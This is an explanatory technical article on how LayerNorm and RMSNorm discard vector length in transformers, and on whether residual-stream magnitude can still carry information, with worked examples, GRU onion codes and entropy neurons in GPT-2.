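# Normalization layers, residual-stream norm growth and massive activations: how far transformers can store information in magnitude

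## How LayerNorm and RMSNorm treat the length of a vector

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token by a vector of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, and changes these vectors layer by layer to predict the next token. Each vector has a direction and a length. Nearly all transformers also contain normalization layers, which bring vectors to a standard size. The two common kinds, LayerNorm and RMSNorm, both discard length, so they affect whether a transformer can store information in the lengths of its vectors.

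Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call each token's running vector its residual stream. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, which processes each token separately. A sublayer "reads" the stream by applying a linear map to it and "writes" to it by adding its output. At any depth, the stream is therefore the embedding plus the sum of all sublayer outputs so far. After the last layer, a final linear map called the unembedding turns the stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary.

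Interpretability researchers mostly look for concepts as directions in such vectors. A magnitude code instead stores the value of a variable in the size of a component. A network could write the digit 3 as three times some vector v and the digit 7 as seven times the same v. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) reports a magnitude code in small recurrent networks that learned to memorize a sequence of tokens and repeat it. In a transformer, a normalization layer stands between any such code and the sublayer that would use it. The models of Elhage and colleagues apply one at every read from the stream, to keep activations and gradients at a healthy scale. Their analysis mostly leaves it out because it can be merged into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling". That simplification is reasonable for studying directions,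 but a study of magnitude codes has to account for the scaling, because it changes the component sizes that hold the values.

### The formulas, and one vector worked by hand

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, designed their method largely for recurrent networks, where the average size of the inputs to the units tends to grow or shrink at every time step. For a vector x with d entries, LayerNorm computes the mean and the standard deviation of the entries and uses them to standardize the vector:

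μ = (1/d) Σ xᵢ

σ = √( (1/d) Σ (xᵢ − μ)² )

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The gain γ and the bias β each have one learned number per dimension, and these numbers are the same for every token.

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that LayerNorm owes its success to the rescaling and that the subtraction of the mean is dispensable. Their RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the entries and does nothing else before the gain:

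rms(x) = √( (1/d) Σ xᵢ² )

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / rms(x)

A recurrent English-to-German translation model with RMSNorm scored 22.4 BLEU (a measure of overlap with reference translations) on the 2014 test set and 23.7 on the 2017 set. With LayerNorm, it scored 22.6 and 23.6. A thousand training steps took 501 seconds with RMSNorm and 665 with LayerNorm. RMSNorm has since become the "de facto standard normalization" (Zhang, Su and colleagues, *Sphere Retraction Normalizations*, 2026).

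Multiplying x by a positive constant c changes the mean to cμ, each deviation from the mean to c(xᵢ − μ), and the standard deviation to cσ, so c cancels from LayerNorm. It also cancels from RMSNorm, because rms(cx) = c · rms(x). This property is called scale invariance. A negative c flips the sign of the standardized vector, so x and −x remain distinguishable. Both papers prove the invariance for normalization applied after a weight matrix, whereas most transformers today normalize the stream before the weights. Invariance to input scaling holds in either position, but as Ba and colleagues note, a network that normalizes only before the weights is no longer invariant to the scale of the weights.

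This example uses x = (9, 1, 3, 3), with every gain set to 1 and every bias set to 0. The mean is 4, and the deviations from it are 5, −3, −1 and −1. Their squares average 9, so σ is 3. The squares of the entries are 81, 1, 9 and 9, which average 25, so the rms is 5. The table also includes 2x, and x with 10 added to each entry.

| Input | μ | σ | LayerNorm output | rms | RMSNorm output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
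| (9, 1, 3, 3) | 4 | 3 | (1.67, −1, −0.33, −0.33) | 5 | (1.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6) |
| (18, 2, 6, 6) | 8 | 6 | (1.67, −1, −0.33, −0.33) | 10 | (1.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6) |
| (19, 11, 13, 13) | 14 | 3 | (1.67, −1, −0.33, −0.33) | 14.32 | (1.33, 0.77, 0.91, 0.91) |

Doubling a vector does not change the output of LayerNorm or RMSNorm, though RMSNorm preserves the ratios between the entries. Adding a constant to every entry changes the output of RMSNorm but not that of LayerNorm.

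In practice the cancellation is not quite exact. Implementations put a small constant ε into the denominator to avoid division by zero; in the LayerNorm formula of *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2026), for example, it stands under the square root, next to the variance. With the same change RMSNorm becomes

RMSNorm(cx) = γ ⊙ x / √( rms(x)² + ε/c² )

and the scale c no longer drops out completely. How much this matters depends on the size of the vector. With ε at 0.00001, a vector of rms 1 comes out at 0.999995, and its double is closer still to 1, a difference of no practical use. A vector of rms 0.001 comes out at about 0.30 and its double at about 0.53. So length does get through for very small vectors, and only for them.

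### Spheres and ellipsoids

The norm, or Euclidean length, of a d-dimensional vector equals its rms times √d, so dividing by the rms gives every vector a norm of √d. RMSNorm (before the gain) therefore rescales each vector to lie on a sphere of radius √d without changing its direction. In four dimensions the radius is 2, and the RMSNorm outputs for x and 2x both have norm 2.

The choice of radius can affect translation quality. Zhang and Sennrich also tried dividing by the norm itself, which puts every vector on a sphere of radius 1 and differs from RMSNorm only by the constant factor √d. In the same translation model, this version scored 20.7 on the 2014 test set, below the 21.7 of the model with no normalization. They hypothesize that a radius that grows with the number of entries makes the method more robust across vectors of different sizes.

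LayerNorm also subtracts the mean before rescaling. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) describes LayerNorm as removing the component of x along the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1), normalizing the remainder to norm 1, and multiplying by √d. The all-ones vector has norm √d, and the projection of x onto it is (μ, μ, …, μ), so subtracting the mean from every entry removes exactly this projection. The standard deviation σ is the norm of the remainder divided by √d, so dividing by σ rescales the remainder to norm √d. In the example, (9, 1, 3, 3) has norm 10 and splits into (4, 4, 4, 4), with norm 8, and (5, −3, −1, −1), with norm 6. LayerNorm removes the first part and shrinks the second to norm 2. Its outputs still lie on a sphere of radius √d, but this sphere has one dimension fewer because it lies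 in the subspace perpendicular to the all-ones vector, as *New Interpretations of Normalization Methods in Deep Learning* (2020) also derives.

Could the gain and bias put the lost length back? They cannot. Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, state the relevant fact as a lemma: every LayerNorm output z satisfies

Σ ( (zᵢ − βᵢ)/γᵢ )² = d

which is the equation of an ellipsoid with its centre at β and half-axes of |γᵢ|√d. The gain stretches the sphere by a different factor in each dimension. After training γ and β no longer change, so all inputs share one ellipsoid, whatever their length.

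The norms of outputs on an ellipsoid vary with the input's direction, which can be mistaken for an effect of the input's length. Suppose the gain is (2, 1, 1, 1) and the bias is zero. RMSNorm maps (9, 1, 3, 3) to (3.6, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6), with norm 3.70, and (1, 9, 3, 3) to (0.4, 1.8, 0.6, 0.6), with norm 2.03. Both inputs have norm 10, but they point in different directions, and the gain doubles only the first dimension. Doubling either input would leave its output unchanged.

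Gupta and colleagues also argue that learned parameters cannot undo LayerNorm, by comparing it with batch normalization, which takes the mean and variance of each dimension over many examples. Those statistics are fixed numbers for each dimension, so a learned gain and bias could undo batch normalization if that helped the network. LayerNorm computes a new mean and standard deviation for every vector, and the 2d learned parameters in its gain and bias cannot restore the original values for all vectors. A simpler argument is that x and 2x produce the same output, so any later function of that output gives the same result for both.

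They measured an average residual-stream norm of 236.85, with a standard deviation of 37.02, in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. After the first LayerNorm of each layer, the average was 21.42 and the standard deviation 0.47. In Llama-3-8B, which uses RMSNorm, the average went from 12.12 to 29.46 and the standard deviation from 3.15 to 0.59. The remaining spread comes from the gain (and in GPT-2 XL the bias) acting on vectors that point in different directions. In Llama-3-8B, a norm of 12.12 over 4,096 dimensions is an rms of about 0.19, and at that size an ε of 0.00001 changes the output by roughly 0.01 percent. The change would be larger for vectors shorter than this average, so their outputs would retain more information about length.

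### The component that only LayerNorm removes

LayerNorm discards a vector's component along the all-ones vector as well as its length. To measure this component in trained models, Gupta and colleagues passed one million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models, five with LayerNorm and two with RMSNorm, and calculated the angle between each hidden vector and the all-ones vector. An angle of 90° means that there is no component to remove. Six of the seven models had average angles between 88.74° (GPT-J 6B) and 90.01° (Llama-3-8B). GPT-2 XL averaged 101.48°, at which the component is about a fifth of the vector's length, and removing it leaves about 98 percent of that length. Gupta and colleagues conclude that subtracting the mean, which removes this component, is redundant when running a trained model, and they recommend RMSNorm.

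As the paper points out, two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so an average angle near 90° mainly indicates that the models make no special use of the direction that mean subtraction removes. The angle also doesn't measure how much worse a model would perform with the subtraction switched off. The Llama models are stronger evidence that transformers can do without it, because they were trained with RMSNorm from the start and perform well.

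A result from 2026 concerns the output side. Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*, show that the output of LayerNorm never varies along one particular direction, which can be read off the gain. The standardized entries always sum to zero, because LayerNorm has subtracted their mean. Each of them equals (zᵢ − βᵢ)/γᵢ, provided that no gain is zero, and so

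Σ zᵢ/γᵢ = Σ βᵢ/γᵢ

for every possible input. The right-hand side is a constant. Along the direction (1/γ₁, 1/γ₂, …, 1/γ_d) the output has zero variance, and Shirodkar and Narayanan call such a direction dead. Weights that read along it can contribute a constant and nothing else.

Unlike LayerNorm, RMSNorm has no direction that depends on the gain γ alone and is dead for all inputs, unless some γᵢ is zero. One counterexample is enough to prove this. If the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in all directions, dividing them by their rms spreads them evenly over a sphere. The gain then gives dimension i a variance of γᵢ², which is zero only if γᵢ is zero.

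Shirodkar and Narayanan checked both claims on 14 transformer models with 160 million to 35 billion parameters. They found the direction in which the output of the final normalization varied least and compared it with the predicted direction. For the nine LayerNorm models, at random initialization, the cosine between the two was at least 0.9999 (1 means identical directions). For the five RMSNorm models it was at most 0.10, about what chance gives. The close agreement for LayerNorm is expected, because the result is an algebraic identity and the check could fail only through measurement error. The models with very uneven gains are more informative. In the image model ViT-B/16, the predicted direction is almost perpendicular to the all-ones vector, with a cosine of 0.007, and the measured direction still matched the prediction to three decimals or better.

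They summarize the difference by saying that RMSNorm preserves all d coordinates of the residual stream. This is right in that RMSNorm removes no fixed direction, but it still discards the vector's length. Its outputs lie on a curved surface with d − 1 dimensions that extends in every direction. The practical difference for magnitude codes is narrow. A quantity stored by adding the same amount to every entry is lost under LayerNorm but can survive RMSNorm, as the third row of the table shows.

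### Pre-norm and post-norm

Whether length disappears from the model altogether depends on where the normalization sits. Write x for the stream before a sublayer, x′ for the stream after it, and F for what the sublayer computes, either attention or the MLP. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, compare two designs:

post-norm: x′ = LayerNorm(x + F(x))

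pre-norm: x′ = x + F(LayerNorm(x))

The original 2017 transformer used post-norm. Pre-norm moves the normalization inside the branch, so the sublayer receives a normalized copy of x while x itself passes on unchanged. It also adds a final normalization before the unembedding.

Transformers moved from post-norm to pre-norm because pre-norm models are easier to train. Xiong and colleagues prove, for a simplified network at initialization, that post-norm produces large gradients near the output. These gradients make training unstable at a high learning rate. Practitioners had dealt with this by using warm-up, in which the learning rate rises slowly from near zero. On a German-to-English translation task, a post-norm model reached about 34 BLEU with warm-up and 8.45 without it. Pre-norm models could be trained without warm-up and reached comparable results in less time.

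Under post-norm, each sublayer ends by placing the stream on its ellipsoid, which removes the length of x + F(x) before the next sublayer begins. Under pre-norm, the stream keeps its length from one layer to the next, but neither the sublayers nor the unembedding receive it.

The stored length can then affect later layers indirectly. Suppose that one token's stream is (9, 1, 3, 3) and another's is (18, 2, 6, 6). An MLP behind RMSNorm receives the same input for both tokens, so it adds the same output to both streams, say (0, 4, 0, 0). The streams are now (9, 5, 3, 3) and (18, 6, 6, 6). The next RMSNorm, again with gains of 1, gives (1.62, 0.90, 0.54, 0.54) for the first and (1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58) for the second. The streams originally differed only in length, but now they also differ in direction, because the same addition turns a long vector less than a short one. Under post-norm with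 no bias, the two streams would have been equal before the MLP ran.

Pre-norm also sets no upper limit on the norm of the residual stream, which tends to grow with depth. Zhang and colleagues connect this with massive activations, which are single entries far larger than all the others. Some newer designs control the norm. Peri-LN, used in the Gemma 2 and Olmo 2 models, normalizes the output of each sublayer as well as its input, and Kan and colleagues prove that the average size of the entries can then grow at most linearly with the number of layers. GeoNorm and the three variants that Zhang and colleagues propose turn each addition into a rotation, so the stream keeps exactly the same norm from the first layer to the last. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on nanoGPT, a small GPT-style model, with up to 36 layers and 6.55 billion training tokens, the new variants reached lower validation losses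 than pre-norm at 24 and 36 layers.

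## Which magnitudes survive: a recurrent network's code put through normalization

The magnitude code in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* comes from a network without normalization layers, so it shows what such a code looks like before anything interferes with it. The network is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a single hidden vector h as its memory. At each step it computes a candidate vector u from the new token and the old memory, and mixes the two:

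h_new = (1 − z) ⊙ h_old + z ⊙ u

The gate z has a value between 0 and 1 for each dimension. The closer the value is to 1, the more the new content replaces the old.

The network read between one and nine random tokens from a set of 30, then a marker, and had to repeat the tokens in order. All the information about the sequence therefore had to fit into the hidden vector at the marker. The researchers trained networks of six hidden sizes on a million sequences. The smallest, with 48 dimensions, repeated 95 percent of the test sequences without error. The next, with 64, repeated 97 percent, and the other four repeated practically all of them.

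The researchers first supposed that the networks store the token at each position in its own linear subspace, a set of directions reserved for that position. To test this, they ran a network on two sequences, copied the contents of one position's subspace from the second run into the first, and checked whether the output changed accordingly. They used training to find the subspaces that made these swaps work best. This succeeded only for the two largest networks. They then supposed that each pair of neighbouring tokens has its own subspace, which also accounted for the network with 256 dimensions and about half the swaps at 128. Neither hypothesis worked at 48 or 64.

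The third hypothesis came from looking at the gates. In a network with 1,024 dimensions, individual gates shut abruptly at different positions, so each group of dimensions froze with a different token in it. In a network with 64, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each token entered the memory at a smaller scale than the one before. With made-up scales, the memory of the sequence a, b, c would be

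h = 1.00 a + 0.10 b + 0.01 c

where a, b and c now stand for the directions of the three tokens. Each token has the same direction wherever it occurs, and the size of its component gives the position. To read the sequence, the output layer picks the dominant direction, which is a. The network then receives a as its next input and removes that component from the memory, leaving b as the largest. The researchers call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to get at the next.

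They tested it by editing. To replace the token at position j, they added the difference between the new and the old token's learned vectors, multiplied by a scale s that depends on the position:

s = gγʲ + βj + b

Each dimension has its own learned parameters g, γ, β and b (here b is an offset, not a token). The table gives the accuracy of all three kinds of intervention, averaged over five training runs.

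| Hidden size | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| One subspace per pair of tokens | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One scale per position (onion) | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Accuracy at size 64 fell from 87 to 21 percent when γ and β were fixed at 1 so that the edit could not learn how the scale changes with position.

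A successful onion edit (last row) does not prove that a network uses an onion code, because the edit also works on the largest networks, which are known to have linear subspaces. The researchers attribute this to gates closing one after another, which looks enough like a decaying scale for the edit to imitate it. There is more evidence of an onion code in the two smallest networks. Both linear searches failed there, although the same search succeeded on equally small networks trained without feeding each output back as input. Probes (small models trained to decode the hidden vector) also failed on the 64-dimensional networks when they had to decode all positions at once, but succeeded when they could remove one token at a time.

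Using scale reduced the number of directions the small networks had to keep apart. Thirty tokens in nine positions make 270 combinations, which would be a lot of directions to separate in 64 dimensions. The onion code needs only 30 directions, but with it the network can read its memory only in order. The researchers suspect that transformers could be under similar pressure, because they pack very many features into a comparatively small residual stream, but the study did not test any transformers.

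### The same code after RMSNorm

The GRU experiments do not show what would remain of an onion code after normalization, so the examples below are calculated from the RMSNorm formula. For simplicity, they divide by the norm instead of the rms and set every gain to 1.

Dividing the vector (4, 3) by its norm, 5, gives (0.8, 0.6). Doubling both components beforehand gives the same output, but doubling only the first gives (8, 3), which becomes (0.94, 0.35). Normalization therefore preserves the ratios between components, which carry the order of the tokens in the example with a, b and c. An output layer that picks the largest component would still choose a.

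However, some sequences would become indistinguishable. With the same made-up scales, the sequence a gives a memory of 1.00 a, and the sequence a, a gives 1.10 a. These vectors differ only in length, so RMSNorm maps them to the same vector. A network would have to record the number of tokens somewhere else. One way is to add a constant component, which turns the difference in length into a difference in direction. With a constant 1 in an unused direction, the two memories are (1, 1) and (1.1, 1), which become (0.71, 0.71) and (0.74, 0.67) when scaled to unit length.

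A constant reference component thus makes a magnitude readable after normalization, but the normalized values also depend on everything else in the vector. Adding an unrelated component of 12 to the original pair gives (4, 3, 12), which has norm 13 and normalizes to (0.31, 0.23, 0.92). The ratio of the first two components is still 4 to 3, but both are less than half what they were after normalization without the third. A neuron that responds when the normalized first component exceeds 0.5 would respond to the original pair but not to this vector, although the stored value is the same.

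This problem has two solutions. If the second component is always 3, a neuron can compare the first component with the second instead of with a fixed number. Dividing both by the same positive number doesn't change which is larger, so an unrelated component can shrink the margin, here from 0.2 to 0.08, but can't reverse the result. The other solution is to make the reference very large. With a constant component of 100, the vector (4, 3, 100) has norm 100.1, and adding the unrelated 12 raises the norm to 100.8. The normalized first component therefore falls only from 0.0400 to 0.0397. A fixed threshold works again, but every useful component is now small compared with the reference.

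### Interference through the shared divisor

Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024) analyse this disturbance for attention in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*. An attention sublayer consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from every token it can attend to. The dot product of the query and a token's key is that token's score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into shares of attention. Some heads need only one kind of information. For example, a head that always attends to the previous token needs only the tokens' positions. The paper's term for the part of the vector that such a head uses is "semantic subspace".

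Without normalization, a linear map P can extract the positional part exactly. Under pre-norm the head gets

P x/|x| = x_pos / |x_pos + x_type + x_prev|

where x_type encodes the token itself and x_prev the token before it. The numerator contains only position, but the denominator depends on all three parts. Menary and colleagues prove that the parts are independent of one another under pre-norm only if each has a fixed length and all are mutually orthogonal, a structure they call orthogonal spheres. This is a strict condition for magnitude codes. If every part must have a fixed length, no part can use its length to store anything, and a part with a single dimension can hold only a plus or a minus.

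They compare this with QKV-Norm, which normalizes queries, keys and values (the vectors whose contents attention passes on) after the linear maps have extracted them. The maps remove unrelated parts of the stream before the division, so the subspaces need only be linearly independent. This protects a stored ratio from the rest of the stream, but QKV-Norm still removes the overall length of each extracted vector, so it doesn't preserve a magnitude stored on its own.

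Scaling a query multiplies all of its scores by the same factor, so it cannot change which token scores highest. Scaling the keys can, because each key comes from a different token with its own divisor. Suppose the right token has a score of 100 and its only rival has 95. Softmax depends on the difference between scores, so a lead of 5 gives the right token about 99 percent of the attention. If unrelated content makes the right token's vector 10 percent longer, its score drops to 90.9 and the rival receives about 98 percent. Menary and colleagues call it circuit collapse when a head that puts nearly all its attention on one token switches to another like this. Smaller disturbances hardly affect such a head, as long as the highest score keeps a clear lead.

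In small pre-norm transformers trained to do addition, 90 percent of the attended vectors, weighted by attention and excluding the first token, had norms within 20 percent of the median for their head. With QKV-Norm, the spread was much wider in the main comparison, though closer to pre-norm's in one variant. This fits the prediction that pre-norm favours vectors of similar length. Adding 1 percent random noise to the norms of queries, keys and values in all layers of the trained pre-norm model at once reduced accuracy by at least 10 percent, mostly through heads that spread their attention widely. Among heads that focused on a single token, 1 percent collapsed at 11 percent noise, or at 7.5 and 5.5 percent in two variants of the model.

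These levels are not far from the natural spread. If the norms followed a bell curve with 90 percent of them within 20 percent of the median, their standard deviation would be about 12 percent. That is an upper limit for the interference, since a trained model may already allow for some of the variation. Menary and colleagues say they did not observe interference itself in a trained model, only the effect of simulating it. Their remedy, QKV-Norm, did about as well as pre-norm on familiar problems (91.0 against 91.4 percent of tokens correct) and worse on the most complex unfamiliar ones (46.8 against 66.7 percent).

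### Length as resistance to later updates

In the earlier pre-norm example, the same addition turned a long vector less than a short one. For an update u at right angles to the stream x, the angle θ of the turn follows from

tan θ = |u| / |x|

An update of norm 20 turns a vector of length 100 by 11.3 degrees and a vector of length 200 by 5.7 degrees.

Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, treat this as a flaw in the architecture. Because a pre-norm sublayer receives only normalized vectors, it cannot adjust the size of its output to the length of the vector it updates. It can at best match the average length over all tokens, so its updates are too weak for tokens with unusually long vectors and too strong for those with short ones. Their alternative scales each update by the current length of the stream, so that it rotates long and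 short vectors by the same angle. It also keeps the length in a separate channel.

The same flaw could also help a model store information in magnitude. Suppose that a sublayer adds the same vector of norm 20 to every token, in a direction that nothing else uses. After normalization, the component in that direction is 0.196 for a stream of length 100 and 0.0995 for one of length 200, so the next sublayer can read the stream's length from that component. The added vector is a constant reference component, like the 1 that separated the sequences a and a, a. A pre-norm model could therefore in principle measure the length of its own residual stream with two sublayers, one to write the constant and one to read it. This, too, is a calculation, not evidence that trained models do it.

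### Experiments that change direction or length

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, tested how much a trained model depends on the direction and the magnitude of its hidden vectors by changing one and holding the other fixed. They worked mainly with Pythia-410M, a 24-layer pre-norm language model with LayerNorm. They either rescaled a vector or rotated it in a random direction without changing its length. To make the two changes comparable, they moved the vector by the same Euclidean distance δ in both cases. Hidden vectors in the layers they changed had norms of about 15 to 25. For a vector of norm 20, a distance of 1 is a 5 percent change in length or a rotation of 2.9 degrees, and a distance of 5 is 25 percent or 14.4 degrees. They applied the change to every token in each of layers 8 to 15 and measured how much the model's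 loss (its error in predicting the next token) rose from a baseline of 4.107 on 281 Wikipedia sentences.

| Distance δ | Loss increase, length changed | Loss increase, direction changed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | 42.9 |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 | 23.2 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 | 1.4 |

In the larger Pythia-1.4B the ratio at a distance of 2 was 56.8, and in OPT-1.3B, another LayerNorm model, it was 32.7.

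This comparison is not a fair test of how much information a model keeps in length. Matching the distances makes the two changes equal in the residual stream, but the sublayers read the stream after normalization, which removes a change in length but not a rotation. At a distance of 5, rotation changed the entropy of attention (how widely a head spreads it) by 0.025 in layer 9, while the change in length left it the same to three decimals and began to affect it only in layer 10. A large ratio at small distances is therefore expected from scale invariance, whatever the model stores. Vardhan and Teja partly anticipate this, noting that LayerNorm absorbs some of the change in length and that equal distances may not be equivalent for the network.

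The more informative result is that changing the length does any damage at all. In a pre-norm network, it can only do so indirectly, by causing updates to turn the altered vectors too much or too little. A 25 percent change, repeated in eight layers, raised the loss by 0.700 in this way.

The order was reversed on grammar, where changing a vector's length did more harm than rotating it. Vardhan and Teja gave the model pairs of sentences that differ in whether the verb agrees with its subject, and counted how often it assigned the higher probability to the correct one. The unaltered model was right in 89.5 percent of cases. At a distance of 5, it was right in 87.9 percent after rotation and 69.1 percent after a change in length. They suggest that length encodes a word's depth in the grammatical structure of the sentence, because the two correlate and changing the length reduced the correlation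 by 75 percent, against 11 percent for rotation. But the original correlation was only 0.142, which accounts for about 2 percent of the variation. Scaling vectors at random would also weaken any correlation with their length, while rotation preserves length by design, so the contrast between 75 and 11 percent is not evidence that the model uses the correlation. The drop in accuracy still needs an explanation. Changing a vector's length may alter the balance between what it already contains and what later layers add, and agreement may be sensitive to this balance.

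In a separate test, a probe given only the direction of a hidden vector identified the word's part of speech in 81.6 percent of cases, close to the 82.3 percent for the whole vector. A probe given only the length was right in 29.7 percent of cases, where chance gives 16.7. A single number could hardly do as well as a thousand, but the length evidently adds very little to the direction.

TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, gave the opposite result for loss, where changing the length did about five times as much damage as rotation at a distance of 2. Vardhan and Teja think the type of normalization is the likely cause, but that is hard to reconcile with the formulas, since RMSNorm discards length just as LayerNorm does. Typical vector length might be a better explanation. A distance of 2 is only a tenth of the length of a vector of norm 20, but it would remove most of a vector of norm 2.5,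 and later updates would then overwhelm what remained. One model is too few to decide between these explanations.

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, draws a similar conclusion from ten larger models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, and cites these experiments in support. He set aside the direction of the token that the model is about to predict and the few directions in which prompts differ most. He then altered the remainder, more than 99 percent of the dimensions, in two ways at about an eighth of the way through the network. One alteration shuffled the entries and flipped signs at random, which keeps the norm and destroys the direction. The other halved the remainder. Shuffling changed the next-token distribution by 2.846 nats on average (Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions), and halving changed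 it by 0.047, a sixtieth as much. When the models generated text from 84 varied prompts, 6.1 percent of the outputs were unchanged after shuffling and 38.8 percent after halving. Shuffling was more disruptive in all ten models.

The two alterations here differ in size. Halving a vector moves it by half its length. A random shuffle with sign flips leaves it roughly at right angles to its original direction, which moves it about 1.4 times its length, nearly three times as far. That alone could explain a good part of the sixtyfold gap. Halving also changes more than length. Guda left the other components unchanged, so their size relative to the halved vector doubled, and normalization preserves relative size. If Guda had halved the entire residual stream, the next sublayer would have received the same input as before.

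## GPT-2 with and without LayerNorm

A pre-norm transformer normalizes the residual stream one last time before the unembedding, so a single divisor scales the scores of all tokens. The previous section described a shared divisor as a source of interference. In GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019, some neurons produce most of their effect through this final divisor. Researchers have since removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 by training the models further, and the resulting models predict text almost as well as the originals. Whether these two findings conflict depends on what removing LayerNorm can show about the original models.

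### Entropy neurons

A neuron here is one unit in the hidden layer of an MLP. It multiplies a learned output vector w by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Most neurons in the last layer raise the scores of some tokens and lower those of others. Katz and Belinkov (2023) and Gurnee and colleagues (2024) independently noticed a few neurons in GPT-2 that hardly favour any token, although their output vectors are unusually long. Training normally penalizes long weight vectors, so these neurons probably reduce the loss in some less direct way. Gurnee and colleagues named them entropy neurons because raising their activation changed the entropy of the output. Entropy is low when a model puts nearly all the probability on one token and high when it spreads the probability over many.

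Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out how entropy neurons operate in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. These neurons write to the residual stream in directions that the unembedding maps almost to zero, so they have little direct effect on the logits. But they increase the stream's norm, which makes the final LayerNorm divide the whole stream by a larger number.

Suppose that three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, so softmax gives the first a probability of 0.87. The residual stream has norm 100, and an entropy neuron adds a vector of norm 173 at right angles to it, in a direction the unembedding ignores. The new norm is √(100² + 173²), or about 200. LayerNorm's divisor therefore doubles, which halves the part of the stream that the unembedding reads. The scores fall to 2, 1 and 0, which has the same effect as raising the softmax temperature from 1 to 2. The probability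 of the first token falls to 0.67 and the entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.83 nats, but the order of the tokens stays the same.

In real models, the bias of the final LayerNorm adds a fixed amount to each token's score after the division, so two tokens with nearly equal scores can still swap ranks.

Here a transformer uses magnitude to encode how confident its output should be. But because LayerNorm is scale-invariant, only the size of the ignored component relative to the rest of the vector matters.

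### Separating the direct effect from the effect through LayerNorm

The unembedding of GPT-2 Small turns 768 numbers into 50,257 scores. With so many more outputs than inputs, it has no need to ignore any direction. Stolfo and colleagues used a singular value decomposition, which sorts the 768 directions by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. The amplification drops sharply to almost zero at around the 755th direction. They treated the last 12 directions as an effective null space and measured how much of a neuron's output vector lies inside it:

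ρ = |V₀ᵀw| / |w|

The columns of V₀ are the 12 directions that span the null space. A neuron with a ρ of 1 writes only into this space. A random vector would have a ρ of about √(12/768), or 0.125. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into the null space.

To find out how much of a neuron's effect passes through LayerNorm, Stolfo and colleagues fixed its activation at its average value, an intervention called mean ablation, and measured the absolute change in the model's loss. They did this in two ways. For the total effect (TE), they let LayerNorm compute a new divisor for the altered stream. For the direct effect (DE), they held the divisor at its old value. The share of the effect that depends on the divisor is then

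1 − DE/TE

If an ablation changes the loss by 0.05 on average, but only by 0.01 with the divisor held fixed, this share is 80 percent.

On 25,600 tokens of web text, the total and direct effects of 100 random neurons from GPT-2 Small's last layer did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons they differed a great deal, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. Across the last layer, the neurons with the largest ρ also depended most on LayerNorm's divisor.

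Llama 2 7B uses RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm, but the mechanism depends only on the division, which both perform. Stolfo and colleagues took the last 40 of the model's 4,096 directions as the null space. They again found a distinct group of neurons that write mostly into it and act mostly through the divisor. When they ablated these neurons over 4,000 tokens, the entropy of the output changed considerably, but the top prediction rarely changed. The divisor accounts for about 80 percent of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2 (a Microsoft model), but for only 30 to 40 percent in Pythia and Gemma, where these neurons work largely by other means.

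Dropout may explain some of the difference. It sets random entries of the stream to zero during training, which encourages a model to store information redundantly. Two versions of Pythia-160M differ only in whether they were trained with dropout. In the version with dropout, the unembedding amplifies its ten or so weakest directions much less than in the other version. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that this leaves more room for entropy neurons, though they did not compare the neurons of the two versions.

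The neurons appear to hedge against confident mistakes. One of the strongest in GPT-2 Small, number 2,378 in the last layer, slightly raises the loss when the model is right but prevents very high losses when it is confidently wrong. In one example, the model wrongly predicts "otherapy" after the fragment "Mes", and the neuron activates and makes the prediction less confident.

The same behaviour is clearer on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens, so that the model could predict the second half by copying the first. The model's entropy fell sharply in the second half, and the activation of neuron 2,378 rose. When they capped the activation at its first-half average, entropy fell by up to a further 70 percent. Two other entropy neurons had a small effect in the opposite direction. The rise in activation comes at least partly from induction heads, which are attention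 heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Disabling the three strongest induction heads lowered the activation of neuron 2,378 nearly to its level on unrepeated text.

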